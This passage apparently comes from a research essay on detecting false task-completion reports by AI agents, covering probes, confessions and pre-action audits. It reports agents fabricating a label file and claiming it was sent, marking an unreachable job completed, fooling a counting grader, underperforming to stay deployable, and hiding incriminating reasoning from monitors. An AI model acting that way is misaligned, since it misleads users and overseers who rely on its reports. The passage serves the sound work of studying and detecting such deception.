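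Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect the deceptive reports, but not on the hidden states of the models that wrote them. They fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed *its* hidden states. On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Its usefulness depended heavily on how many false alarms a user would accept:

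| False alarms, as a share of neutral turns | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

GLM did not write the reports, so its hidden states cannot contain the reporting model's beliefs. Probing GLM is closer to using it as a judge and reading its verdict from its activations instead of its answer. Anyone with the transcript can repeat this check, including a customer who has no access to the reporting model, but it no longer tests whether that model believed its report.

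The data also contain little evidence of what the agents knew. Zhang and colleagues count an omission as concealment only if the agent had already seen the fact it left out. In the probe test, 37 of the 39 deceptive runs contained an explicit false claim, so the test hardly covers concealment.

### Finding examples of belief

To train a probe for belief, a researcher needs examples in which the model's belief is already known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples.

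The three researchers treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps us predict what the system will do. This often works with animals, because we have a fair idea of what an animal wants and can infer its beliefs from its actions. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had really changed Gemini's belief. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training the probe on a mislabelled example.

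This is easier to study in agents than in chatbots because agents act as well as talk. In one AgentDecept task, the user wanted an agent to forward the return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. This is hard to explain as a misreading, since the agent had made the file itself. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent assigned to revoke a login credential correctly noted that it could not reach the system and that the credential's status was unknown, but then reported the job as completed.

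Cases like these could supply better labels, though Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour outside constructed tests has more possible explanations. For example, the agent may be following a habit from training, without trying to change what the user believes.

A researcher could instead take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a stated intention to mislead. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect only deception that the model puts into words, and newer models may put deception into words less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

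Different kinds of lie may also need different probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared fabrication, exaggeration and omission and found no consistent order of difficulty across datasets and layers. Training on a mixture of all three did not automatically help. A probe that detects the fabricated claim "Customer emailed" might therefore miss a report that leaves the email out. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the internal state used to detect deception can differ from the one that controls it, so a probe may detect a state that accompanies a false statement but doesn't produce it.

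### Trained confessions

A developer can also ask the model whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a separate "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

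In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage counts all answers, including those where the model followed its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of answers, a 4.4% rate would mean it left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, a small false report of completion. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

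*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing rewards. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, pointing to the trick is easy to do and easy to verify. Honesty earns more reward there as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time.

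The argument is convincing for admissions but weaker for denials. To check the statement "I met every instruction", a grader has to check all the original work, which it may have been unable to do in the first place.

A later training run made the model more likely to link its bad behaviour to a specific instruction it had failed to follow. But on a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model admitted to giving wrong answers, but often did not say that it gave them to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

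For order 1182, a confession would have to list the email as an instruction and assess it separately, which might remind an agent that had lost track of it. The refund error is harder to catch this way, because an agent that takes "queued" to mean "paid" would sincerely repeat the error in its confession. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as a model not realising it had made a mistake.

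A confession is also another report from the same model. Training gave the model less incentive to lie in a confession than in its other reports, but a customer has to take the developer's word for that. The customer can still verify particular admissions, for example by checking the mail server when the agent confesses that it sent no email.

### Auditing before acting

Some systems make the agent check its reasoning before it acts. In *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes several lines of reasoning in different styles and selects a varied set. It then searches each step for faults such as missing assumptions, contradictions and unjustified inferences. It repairs only the faulty steps, checks again and acts once no faults remain.

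Yuan and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean these lines of reasoning, which are text, like the report itself. The step "the service returned 'queued', so the customer has the money" would count as an unjustified inference if the model noticed it. The researchers tested the method on question answering, not completion reports, and its gains over other methods were mostly small. One Llama model got 43.7% of a set of multi-step questions exactly right with the method, 43.1% with the best rival method and 34.8% on its own.

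### Could a standard require belief again?

A firm that runs an open-weight model can now inspect its agent's internal state, much as Vieira and colleagues could with AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak program uses its belief base to choose a plan, so an inspector can read the same beliefs the program acts on. A probe, however, gives a statistical estimate of a state that nobody has identified as a belief. MCAIR's labels, for example, indicate whether a report matches the records, not whether it matches a belief.

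Two inspectors who follow the same procedure might examine different layers of a model. When Xu and colleagues repeated their selection procedure on three random splits of the data, it chose layers 23, 14 and 31 of Qwen3-14B. The resulting probes worked about equally well, so the choice of layer does not matter when a probe is only used to raise an alarm. It would matter in a dispute over whether the seller's agent believed the goods had shipped, because the inspectors' probes could produce opposite results.

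The buyer also needs the seller's model weights to run such a probe. If the seller publishes the score instead, the buyer has to trust that too. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the seller computed the score correctly, but not that the score measures what the model believes.

Better probes might fix some of these problems, but a sincerity test would still pass the agent that misreads "queued" and honestly reports what it believes. Access to internals therefore does not make belief a workable condition for messages between strangers. Within a single firm, it can give some evidence of Singh's subjective commitment, which Singh had ruled out for open systems.

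### Deciding what to check

Checking every report against the bank's records takes time, and a probe can help the shop choose which ones to check even if it doesn't measure belief. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false. At roughly the error rates of MCAIR's probe for Qwen3-8B, the probe would flag about 140 reports, including 42 of the false ones. Checking 140 reports at random would turn up about seven. Most of the flagged reports would still be true, so a flag is a reason to look up the payment but doesn't show that the agent's report was false.

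The shop should also keep checking a random sample of the reports that raise no alarm, to find out what its probe misses. MCAIR gave a risk of just 0.0004 to an agent that answered "Philosopher's Stone" after opening a file of random text, and a probe may do no better than chance on a new kind of task. Xu and colleagues also did not test agents that had learned to evade the monitor.

Internal signals might also help to separate mistakes from deception, which the bank's records cannot do. The evidence for this is thin so far, because the labels used to train these probes do not distinguish the two. A confession can help a little, because an agent that later admits the refund was only queued must have had the information it needed. But it may have understood that information only on the second reading. A probe that worked while the agent was writing its report could settle whether it understood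 at the time, but nobody has yet shown that a probe can do this.

The answer would affect the fix. If the agent misunderstood "queued", the payment service could return "queued, customer not yet paid" instead. That change wouldn't help if the agent understood "queued" and wrote "issued" anyway.
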